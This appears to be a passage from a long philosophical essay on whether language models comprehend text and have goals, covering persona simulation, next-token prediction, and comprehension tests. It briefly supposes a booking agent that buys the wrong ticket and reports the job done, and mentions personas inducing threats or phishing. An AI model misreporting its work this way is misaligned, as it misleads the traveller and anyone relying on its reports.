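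This result shows that the stored numbers, and not only the text, affect what the model writes. In ordinary use, however, the text and the weights determine those numbers almost exactly. When a conversation moves to another server, the software usually recomputes them. That may matter to someone who wants to know whether one mind persists when the conversation moves from a server in Vancouver to one in Texas. For functional comprehension, it is enough that the later passes still apply the condition "before ten", wherever they run.

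The loop also may not have settled something before writing it down. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has to think of an object and the user guesses. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have chosen one at the start. The same could happen with a train that the user asked it to choose in secret. Shanahan and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the model first writes its choice in text that the user can't see. Reasoning models routinely write hidden text before they answer, so whether a system has already chosen a train can depend on whether the loop we are judging includes hidden text.

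### Whether it "only predicts the next token"

The redescription fallacy is to conclude that the network inside the loop can't reason about trains because it only predicts the next token. Some people dismiss these distinctions for that reason. Millière and Buckner identify two mistakes in the argument. It ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things besides prediction. It also confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. "Assigns a probability to the next token" is true of a base model, but it describes only the form of the output. The network might have arrived at "35" by comparing three arrival times with ten o'clock, or by repeating the last number that appeared after a "9".

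Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares training with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans for survival and reproduction, yet someone working on a maths problem is thinking about maths, not about sex or how good grades lead to a good job and eventually to children. Similarly, prediction shaped the model, but the processes inside it needn't look like prediction. Alexander's example is research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents quantities such as the current position in the line as points on a curve that coils through six dimensions, and it compares them by rotating the curves, which is very different from looking up which token usually follows another.

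Alexander admits that the comparison is "slightly off". Evolution corresponds better to the AI companies, which design the learning process, while next-token prediction corresponds to what a brain does as it learns. Alexander bases the second comparison on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. The revised version correctly separates designing a learning process from learning itself, but it depends on a theory of the brain, whereas the simpler version needed only natural selection.

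"Next-token predictor" describes a base model much better than "reproduction machine" describes a person, because a base model was trained to predict the next token and does so on every pass, while people don't reproduce every time they think. But the label doesn't explain how the model makes its predictions, and after a lot of reinforcement learning, it is doubtful that the output is still a prediction.

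Another difference is that people act on the world and find out what happens, as when a child misjudges a step and falls over. During pretraining, a model predicts text that other people have already written, and a bad guess has no effect on the text that follows. Reinforcement learning makes this difference smaller, because the model's own attempts then determine its reward. Alexander mentions the difference between tokens and sense data but leaves it for a later essay.

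The comparison also applies to systems that plainly comprehend nothing. A table of how often each word follows each other word is also produced by fitting text, and it contains only those frequencies. So Alexander's argument removes a bad reason for denying that a model comprehends, but it isn't a reason to think that the model does, and it doesn't settle whether training gives a model goals. Millière and Buckner conclude that we usually have to study the trained model. They accept that some limits follow from the design alone, because networks of this type provably can't solve certain problems without changes to the architecture or to how they are run.

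### Models as simulators of characters

A base model can write dialogue equally well for a helpful travel clerk and for a tourist who misreads every timetable. Shanahan and colleagues, building on a 2022 essay by the writer Janus, therefore separate the simulator from the characters it simulates. The simulator consists of the base model, the sampling loop and an interface. They compare it to an improvising performer because it doesn't commit to one role in advance. Many characters are consistent with the first few lines of a conversation, and each new line rules some out.

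On this view, the characters can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own. When users coax a chatbot into making threats, they haven't uncovered its true personality, because there isn't one. This view also treats false statements as role play. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which names France, the 2018 winner, as the champion. The model is playing the part of a knowledgeable person in 2018, who would have said the same.

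Comprehension and goals can then belong to different things. Suppose a user asks the assistant to play the tourist, and the tourist recommends the £6 train. If we keep changing the fares and times and the tourist still picks a wrong train every time, which is far more often than chance would allow, the model must be using the timetable to avoid the right one. The running model therefore comprehends the timetable, although the tourist doesn't. But the goal of getting to York belongs to the tourist, not the model.

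Shanahan and colleagues confine their account to base models, which have not been post-trained. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think we can understand a conversation with a chatbot as a conversation with this character, who is roughly like someone in a story the model is writing.

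Recent experiments suggest that the choice of character can affect more of the network's internal processing than my tourist example implies. Beckmann and Butlin report work by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it favours a task. When the model played the default assistant, activation along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When it took on an "evil" persona, activation was strong for phishing. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found something similar for a direction that tracks whether the model represents a claim as true. If what the model represents as true depends on the character, we can't assume that every character draws on the same information.

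Some roles affect a model less deeply. Beckmann and Butlin also cite a study in which models played historical figures such as Darwin convincingly while their representations of what is true changed little. Training that made a model broadly malicious changed those representations more. Anyone testing a model's comprehension should therefore keep the character fixed, or check whether changing it affects more than the style of the answers.

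### What a user is talking to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls the thing users talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had the belief, whether or not it really does. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers admitting that such states are "cheap". Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat. Quasi-belief is therefore a much weaker standard than functional comprehension.

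Chalmers locates the quasi-agent in a thread, a series of runs that each take over the conversation history from the one before. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors*, a forum post, compares this kind of entity to an online shopping cart, which may run on machines around the world but still keeps the items customers put in it.

A thread can also pass from one model to another, as when a company's software sends a difficult question to a slower reasoning model. Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same thing. Beckmann and Butlin think one mind, if there is one, has replaced another, because the new model has to reread the text and compute its own activations. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the plan to end on "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit" instead. Congdon suggests that software could alternate between two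 models at every token. Congdon has not tried this but expects that the text would still be coherent, and concludes that threads exist only at a very fine grain, if at all.

Keeling and Street defend the view that the characters themselves can have minds. They say Birch looks for the character's mind inside the model, when it emerges from the exchange between the user and the model. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", which lets us describe or predict something more efficiently than a complete account of its physical details would. If we predict a conversation best by treating the clerk as having beliefs and desires, then on Dennett's view the clerk has them.

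A problem with this reasoning is that it also seems to give minds to characters in games. Keeling and Street imagine two people playing Dungeons & Dragons as the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. Treating the Queen as a person helps to predict the game, but we can explain it more simply with just the players' minds than by adding minds for the characters. Keeling and Street deny that we can explain away a chatbot's character like this. Their case is stronger if Shanahan and colleagues are right that the simulator has no beliefs or goals, because then there is no mind like a player's to explain what the clerk does. But Keeling and Street argue only that their view is plausible, and it depends on Dennett's account of what it takes to have a mind.

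Congdon has a more practical objection to attributing beliefs and desires to the thread. A single instruction to play a villain can reverse them, so they may be predictions about one context rather than lasting states. Beckmann and Butlin respond to cases like this by suggesting that a mind might last only as long as one persona. They leave open whether this view is better than counting the whole run of one model in one conversation as a single mind.

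### Acting through tools

Whether the clerk is real matters less when the model has tools, because the traveller gets a ticket either way. Shanahan and colleagues say that once a model's role-play can affect the world, for example through email, the distinction between acting for itself and playing a character who does so looks "a little moot". Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, adds that we can use the word "belief" with less caution as a system gains vision and the ability to act. A text-only chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water, but a system that can query the timetable can find out that the 9:35 arrival is running late and choose again.

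Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models are autonomous agents. They argue that a model isn't the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own goals and is only partly the source of its interactions with its surroundings. These are good reasons not to think of a booking system as like an animal, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition doesn't require this kind of autonomy.

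To assess comprehension, we should judge a particular trained model as it runs, with a specified prompt and tools and a record of any human help. The prompt matters partly because it can change the character. To assess goals, the agent system is the best candidate, provided it keeps to one character for the whole task. Unlike the stored weights or a single pass, it chooses between actions that lead to different outcomes. If the £9 train sells out, it might buy the £14 ticket, which still meets the traveller's condition, or buy the £6 one and report that the job is done.

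## Whether good prediction requires comprehension

A running model that picks the £9 train may have compared the arrival times, or it may have reached the right answer in some cruder way. We can test which. But some people think that we can largely settle the matter by considering how models learn, because nothing can predict text really well without understanding what the text is about. Their argument goes like this:

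1. Processes in the world produce text. A railway lies behind a timetable, and a plot that the novelist worked out in advance lies behind the last chapter of a detective novel.
2. The state of the process affects which words come next.
3. The best possible predictor therefore keeps track of that state, as far as the text so far reveals it.
4. Training moves a model towards better predictions, so it also moves the model towards tracking these processes and using the results, which is functional comprehension.

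The first two steps are hard to deny, and there are mathematical proofs of versions of the third. The fourth is weaker, because a model can often improve its predictions without tracking anything, and training may stop far short of the best possible predictor.

### What lies behind the text

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, another page of their book's online supplement. A student interviews a physics professor, who thinks silently before answering, and the transcript ends up on the internet. To predict the answer, a model has to predict the silent thinking, including what the professor knows and how they will apply it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if a model could predict a novel answer the first time it appeared, it could reason about physics at least as well as the professor. That seems right, but few tokens in the transcript require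 such reasoning to predict. The answer might begin "Well, that depends on the", and a model can predict most of those words without any physics.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that a system can predict the next token well only if it understands the "underlying reality" behind that token. The blog post *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024) objects that text records how people think about the world rather than the world itself. If a professor is wrong about something, for example, the best prediction of what the professor will write repeats the mistake.

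This is a fair correction, but people's ideas are not the only thing that shapes text. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, mentions the results sections of scientific papers. There the outcome of the experiment determines which number comes next, whatever the scientists expected. (Whether text alone could teach anyone what words refer to is a separate dispute, best known from a thought experiment about an octopus.)

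### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Claude Shannon (1951), the founder of information theory, had someone guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, and supplied the right character after each mistake. The guesser got 89 of the 129 letters and spaces right. In the phrase "shabby red carpet", they missed the "c" and then got every remaining letter. Shannon concluded that anyone who speaks a language has, without being aware of it, "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language".

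Shannon measured predictability in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a loss in bits is the training loss computed with a base-2 logarithm instead of the natural one. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to 4.14, and knowing the two preceding letters reduces it to about 3.3. Shannon estimated that around 100 letters of context reduce it to roughly one bit. Tables of letter combinations cannot account for all of that drop, since knowing what people keep in rooms also helps to predict what follows "shabby red c".

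Shannon's game shows that people who comprehend English can predict it well, but not that comprehension is necessary for predicting it well. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, cite a 2022 study in which language models were better than people at predicting the next token of web text. Few people would say that those models understood the text better than human readers did. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the models' greater general knowledge may partly explain the result.

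In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) gives an example where comprehension does seem necessary. Williamson hides one symbol in a proof from a graduate geometry textbook. A mathematician can tell from the wording alone that the symbol must name a point, but a reader has to know some geometry and have read the previous page to be nearly sure which point. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". Even in this example, the wording accounts for part of the accuracy on a single token, and comprehension adds the rest.

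### The detective novel in bits

Sutskever's best-known example has the same structure. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) transcribes a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, in which Sutskever imagines a long detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the name. Sutskever argues that to predict it better, the model has to understand the book better.

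Suppose that there are five suspects, each with a one-token name. A model with no idea who did it gives each name a probability of 0.2, and its loss on the name is

−log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits.

Another model has noticed that the doctor claims to have heard the clock strike ten, although the clock stopped at nine. It gives the doctor's name a probability of 0.95. If the doctor did it, the loss is

−log₂ 0.95 = 0.07 bits.

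Solving the mystery therefore saves 2.25 bits. If the novel is 100,000 tokens long, the average saving is

2.25 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.00002 bits per token.

(If the second model is wrong in one such novel out of twenty, and spreads the other 0.05 evenly over the other suspects, its average saving is 1.94 bits. This rounds to the same figure per token.)

Comprehension lowers the loss, and training can respond to this even though the average loss barely changes. As in the cabinet example, the slope of the loss with respect to the right token's score is the token's probability minus 1. That is −0.8 for the guessing model and −0.05 for the one that solved the case, so training pushes the guessing model much harder at that token. Following the plot also helps elsewhere, for example when the doctor has to explain where they were at ten. If it lowered the loss by 2.25 bits at a thousand places in the book,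 the average would fall by about 0.02 bits per token.

But a good average loss is very weak evidence that a model can solve the mystery. Suppose the guessing model is slightly better at predicting commas, which saves it 0.0001 bits per token. Over the novel it saves 10 bits, so it gets the better average even though it can only guess who did it. Measurements are also too noisy to reveal such a small difference. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) puts the noise in measurements of how well models predict English at about 0.02 bits per *character*, thousands of times the detective's contribution. Running both models on the same text would remove some of this noise, but not the effect of the commas.

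A model might predict the culprit's name well without using the clues. In many detective novels, the person the police arrest in chapter three turns out to be innocent, and the helpful friend of the family is a plausible suspect. If a model used such conventions to give the doctor a probability of 0.5, its loss would be 1 bit. That would be more than half of the possible reduction in loss, achieved without using the clock. If the novel is famous, the name might also have appeared in a review in the model's training data.

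*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds that in many kinds of text, models' predictions keep improving as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters, although models learn this long-range structure only gradually. But 10,000 characters is only a few pages, and the clue about the clock might be two hundred pages before the solution.

### Tracking a hidden process

Sutskever also mentions an early OpenAI network that was trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units came to track whether a review was favourable. This fits the third step of the argument, but nobody knows exactly what process produces Amazon reviews, so we can't compare the network with the best possible predictor.

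Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, avoided this problem by generating the text themselves. In one example, a source produces 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats. An observer who joins partway through has to work out where in the cycle the source is.

If the observer sees 0 1, the random digit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely if the observer sees 1 0. Either the 0 was the random digit and the fixed 0 comes next, or the 1 was the random digit and the fixed 1 comes next, and both possibilities have the same chance. If the next digit is 0 in both cases, the predictions then differ. After 0 1 0, the following digit must be 0, but after 1 0 0, it must be 1. An observer who had remembered only that the chances were equal could not tell these cases apart. To predict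 well later, the observer has to keep information that makes no difference to the prediction now.

This requirement follows from a theorem for a network that carries forward only a summary of what it has read. It is less clear whether it holds for transformers, the attention-based networks behind almost all current language models, because they can look back at the earlier digits and recompute their place in the cycle. Shai and colleagues therefore tested this experimentally.

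They trained small transformers on two harder sources. For every possible sequence, they calculated an ideal observer's beliefs, the probabilities it should assign to each hidden state of the source. They then tested whether a probe, a simple formula fitted to read a given fact off a network's activations, could recover those beliefs. For one source, the ideal beliefs form an intricate fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the probe found the same pattern in the network's activations. The pattern became clearer during training. It also appeared when they fitted the probe on a fifth of the data and checked it on the rest, but it disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences.

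The second source produces two random digits and then a third that indicates whether the first two differ. Many beliefs about this source give the same prediction for the next digit. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the beliefs represented in the network closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). The network's distances matched those between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that would matter only for later digits, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

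This is strong evidence that next-token training can produce the tracking that the argument predicts. But the sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. An ideal observer's beliefs about English would need more dimensions than a network's activations have, so a model would have to compress them and might drop the clock. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network updates these beliefs the way an ideal observer would. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) works out part of the mechanism. It finds a different fractal partway through the network and attributes it to the way attention combines earlier tokens, giving less weight to distant ones.

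### Features that don't help with the next token

When the doctor mentions the clock, remembering that it had stopped may not help to predict the next word at all. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how training can strengthen such a feature anyway. They describe three routes:

- In direct learning, the feature helps to predict the very next token.
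- In pre-caching, attention at a later position uses the feature. If the model mispredicts the culprit's name, training can change how the network processes the sentence about the clock.
- In circuit sharing, a computation that helps at one position also runs at others, because the network uses the same weights everywhere.

To see how much pre-caching matters, Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on simple children's stories and blocked pre-caching in some of them. The blocked models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the others, but represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well. Apparently, models don't need pre-caching for simple grammar but do need it for something else that helps predict stories. The same account explains why models trained on the board game Othello represent squares less accurately when those squares don't affect the next legal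 move, though still better than chance.

This makes the fourth step of the argument more plausible, because training on the next token can reward preparation for much later ones. But it doesn't show that models plan ahead. Rofin and colleagues estimated which features in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, mainly affect later predictions, and found that these features were less useful than others for predicting tokens a few places ahead. The researchers conclude that a model's ability to look ahead comes from overlap between what helps now and what helps soon, not from planning. The "rabbit" that appeared in Claude's activations before it wrote its rhyming line does look like planning. Both results could be right if planning is useful for rhymes but rare in ordinary text, or if the two models differ.

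### Where next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed an easy puzzle that models fail to learn from next-token training. Several chains of numbered points lead from one starting point, and the model has to write the route to a given goal. The prompt lists the links in random order, such as 44→9, 12→7, 7→31 and 12→44, and then gives the start, 12, and the goal, 9. The answer is 12, 44, 9. To choose 44 rather than 7 after 12, the model has to look ahead, and the easiest way is to start at the goal and work backwards.

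During training, however, the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. Once it has seen 44, it only needs to find the link that starts with 44. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. The cheat works for every step except the first. Once the model has learned it, the later steps no longer help it discover the backwards method, and the first step alone provides too little guidance.

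Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 of these puzzles until the models got every training example right. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models chose the first step more or less at random, so with five chains they were right about one time in five. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that chain to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

An even guess among five chains has a loss of 2.32 bits, the same as an even guess among five suspects. If the route has four steps and the model guesses one this way but predicts the other three perfectly, its average loss is only 0.58 bits per token, even though it can find the goal only by chance.

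The network itself could solve the puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models learned to do so when trained to write the route from the goal back to the start. Training a model to predict the whole route without seeing the correct earlier steps also worked, but only for some of the easier puzzles.

In the chain puzzle, the model never learns to predict the crucial token. A more familiar objection, which Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute to LeCun among others, is that small errors accumulate over a long answer. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. Such a model still predicts each token well, though, and software could check its work and go back after a mistake.

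*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) re-examines whether teacher forcing is to blame and points out that training without the correct earlier steps did not work consistently. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) starts from the same diagnosis. According to Rofin and colleagues, its remedy is to change the order of tokens in the training text.

It is unclear how often ordinary text causes this problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that it affects storytelling. A novelist may plan a character's backstory so that it can later resolve the conflict. A model that always sees the backstory before it has to predict the resolution may learn only to fit the resolution to the backstory, and then write stories with contrived endings. They also cite theoretical work showing that some otherwise unlearnable tasks become learnable when the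 training text spells out the intermediate steps before the answer. A reasoning model could write the route backwards in its hidden text and then copy it out in the right order. Reinforcement learning helps in another way, because a model that follows the wrong chain perfectly still gets no reward.

### Perfect predictors and actual ones

Yudkowsky's prime-number example involves a token that may be too hard for any model to predict. The internet probably has a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Writing "8633, 89, 97" is easy, because the writer can pick two primes and multiply them. But to predict "89" after "8633", a model has to factor 8633. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models obviously won't manage this with large primes. The example still shows that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it, so models aren't limited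 to human ability just because people wrote their training text.

Yudkowsky went further and said that the task GPT models train on is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Jan Kulveit replied that performance on the task can indeed exceed human ability, but rejected the reasoning. Kulveit argued that human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Neither brains nor models come close, because both have limited resources and have to use them where they help most. Kulveit added that people would benefit from predicting lottery numbers, but that this tells us very little about people.

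The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's claim that predicting people's errors takes more intelligence than making them. If someone always makes the same kind of mistake, the simplest way to predict it is often to reproduce the faulty process. If the mistake is random, predicting it would take far too many resources. A model with limited resources could treat the list of primes similarly. It could learn roughly how long the first prime should be and spread its probability over numbers of that length. Once the first prime was in the text, it could get the second by division. Most of the difficulty would remain in predicting the first prime, and the model would not have learned to factor.

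In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky replied that the post was meant only as a response to people who think a model can't become smarter than the text it imitates. Kulveit agreed that a model can, but still thought that comparing the difficulty of the two tasks was "a type error". Kulveit's point matters more for the question of comprehension, because an unlimited task leaves room for unlimited improvement, but we can't infer from this how much a given model has learned.

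Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, made this point with a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption. But a program that wins a third of its games has done no better than chance, so the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to be impressed by the program.

Williamson gives the usual formula for how actual models approach the limit:

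L(N, D) = L∞ + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here L is the loss after training, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. L∞ is the lowest possible average loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. Larger models with more data get closer to it, but the other two terms never reach zero. The formula describes only the average loss, so it doesn't show whether a larger model got better at predicting a murderer's name or at predicting commas.

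Christiano also asks where a model's ability comes from. A model might predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it might get there by predicting how a person would reason through the story step by step. If the second method works better, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Copied steps can still lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when a person takes them, so a functional definition has no reason to discount them, provided they also work in unfamiliar cases.

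To use prediction as evidence of comprehension, we should look at the tokens whose prediction depends on comprehension. We could give a model an unpublished detective novel in which a stopped clock contradicts the doctor's story, and record the probability it assigns to the doctor's name when the culprit is revealed on the last page. Then we could change the clue so that the clock never stopped and the evidence contradicts the cook's story instead. A model that used the clue would now assign a higher probability to the cook's name, whereas one that relied on the conventions of detective fiction would probably still assign a higher probability to the doctor's.

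## Testing comprehension by what a model can do

Changing the clue in a detective novel tests a model purely by its output. People disagree about how much any test of this kind can establish. Chen and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured falls and reads off the answer. EQUATION calculates the answer with the formula

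d = 0.5 × g × t²,

where d is the distance in metres, t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8. For a fall of 2 seconds it gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 4 = 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so it is wrong about some real falls. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, but it isn't obvious that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better.

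### Ability or internal structure

On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do, so LOOK-UP understands more if this test covers the ability we care about. On a model-based account, understanding is a matter of having the right internal structure, and a test score is only indirect evidence of that. EQUATION then understands more, because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only a list of numbers.

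An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the test includes times that aren't in the table. If we add 20 questions about such times to an original test of 100, LOOK-UP misses all 20 and its score falls from 83% to 69% (83 out of 120). EQUATION then scores higher if it keeps its success rate of 76%.

Functional comprehension is based on ability, but any test covers only some of the situations where a system might need that ability. Chen and colleagues ask whether, if EQUATION does well on falls in a vacuum, we should credit it with understanding falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. Model-based accounts have a different problem, because we would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if their brain encoded it but they regularly misapplied it.

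### Block's machine

LOOK-UP fails when a question is missing from its table, but we can imagine a complete table. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers store every possible hour-long conversation in which one side talks like an intelligent person. Whenever the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. It can discuss anything sensibly for an hour, although it only searches stored conversations.

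Block defended the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically whatever their inputs, yet only one might be intelligent.

If we agree that the machine isn't intelligent, the example proves that passing a behavioural test doesn't guarantee intelligence. The machine would even pass the test of deleting a clause from a lease, because its programmers also stored the conversations about the shorter lease. Someone with a strictly behavioural definition, such as Legg and Hutter's, could reply that the machine does comprehend for an hour. Either way, the example doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence about machines that people can build.

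Nobody could build a machine that stored an answer to every plausible question. Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter implies about 2⁶⁰⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, plausible texts of 600 letters, and the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, hold less than 3 trillion bits. Millière and Buckner cite studies showing that language models memorise some training passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to memorise and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A real model must therefore have some way of answering questions whose answers it hasn't stored.

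### Unseen and altered questions

That way might still be crude. A sceptic can say that models interpolate, meaning they handle new cases only when these are close enough to training examples. If a table has entries for falls of 2 and 3 seconds (19.6 and 44.1 metres), averaging them gives 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, which is close to the formula's 30.6. But if the table stops at 3 seconds, averaging its entries cannot give the distance for a fall of 10 seconds, which is 490 metres by the formula.

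Unseen questions rule out recall of a stored answer, and this can change a model's score. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. To rule out interpolation as well, the questions have to differ from the training data in a known way. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where each verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two.

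A model can also answer an unseen question correctly for the wrong reason. The Yale Review describes a network that classified pictures of skin lesions accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often did. Testing the network on new pictures from the same source would not have exposed this, but removing the ruler would have.

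Researchers at Apple altered school maths problems in a similar way, by adding irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A solver that treats every number in a school problem as relevant might subtract the five. In 2025, all the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

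Newer models do better on questions designed to mislead. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions on space, time and social situations, some of them trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7% and the model Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The benchmark's site has since crossed out its claim that people outperform every model it tested.

Mentioning that some of the kiwis are small should not change the answer, so a model that had memorised "190" would pass. We therefore also need to alter the problem in ways that should change the answer. For example, if Oliver picks 45 kiwis on Friday, the total becomes 45 + 58 + 90 = 193.

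### Defining a concept and then using it

Teachers usually need only a few questions to find out whether a student understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few are enough because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can reveal the mistake.

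Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). The correct interpretation is f\*. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they have f\*. But a model might misinterpret the concept in a way that no person would, and could then pass the keystone even though its f differs from f\* on other text. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name.

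The study used definitions as its initial test of comprehension, asking seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to recognise examples of each concept, produce examples that met certain constraints, and edit text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got about 27% of the recognition questions wrong, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 because the figure is doubled so that 1 represents guessing.

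In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a rhyme that fit the scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme. To see how common such contradictions were, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which of the two it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so only 2% of the time but failed 39% of the production tasks. It may have had stable misconceptions, as people do, or understood the concepts but overlooked the constraints.

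One objection is that giving a definition is too easy a test of comprehension, since students can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required correct answers to several recognition questions, and found that this made success on further questions only modestly more likely. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would do that in only about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰).

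A bigger weakness is that no group of people took the same tests. The paper gives examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept supposedly wouldn't make, but it doesn't measure how often such people make them. The models are also old by now, so we can infer little from their failure rates about the models of late 2026. The experiment does show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use the concept.

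### Consistency across related questions

Models can also give contradictory answers to logically connected questions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes that a model understands a set of words to the extent that nobody can exploit such contradictions by betting against it. We treat the probability the model gives a claim as the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. Suppose the model gives 0.7 to "Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn" and 0.5 to "Mont Blanc is not higher than the Matterhorn". A bettor sells the model one ticket on each claim for a total of £1.20. Exactly one claim is true, so the bettor pays out £1 and keeps 20p without needing to know which one it is.

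Formally, a model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no bettor who combines at most k related claims can guarantee a profit above ε. Dragonevskiy measures profit per unit staked. The bettor in this example sold two tickets, so that profit is 0.10, and the model would fail a test with k = 2 and ε = 0.05. As far as anyone knows, checking a large set of claims for every possible contradiction is computationally intractable, so Dragonevskiy concludes that people and machines can understand only to a degree.

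Predicting text well can lead a model to contradict itself. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, with 80% of the formal passages coming from the first group and 80% of the informal ones from the second. The best possible predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. A bettor could sell the model a ticket on the claim at 0.8, buy one from it at 0.2 and keep the difference whether or not the claim is true. Both numbers are correct as predictions of what the writers would say, but the style of a user's question is no evidence about the answer. The best predictor of this text therefore can't be consistent across styles, however large it is.

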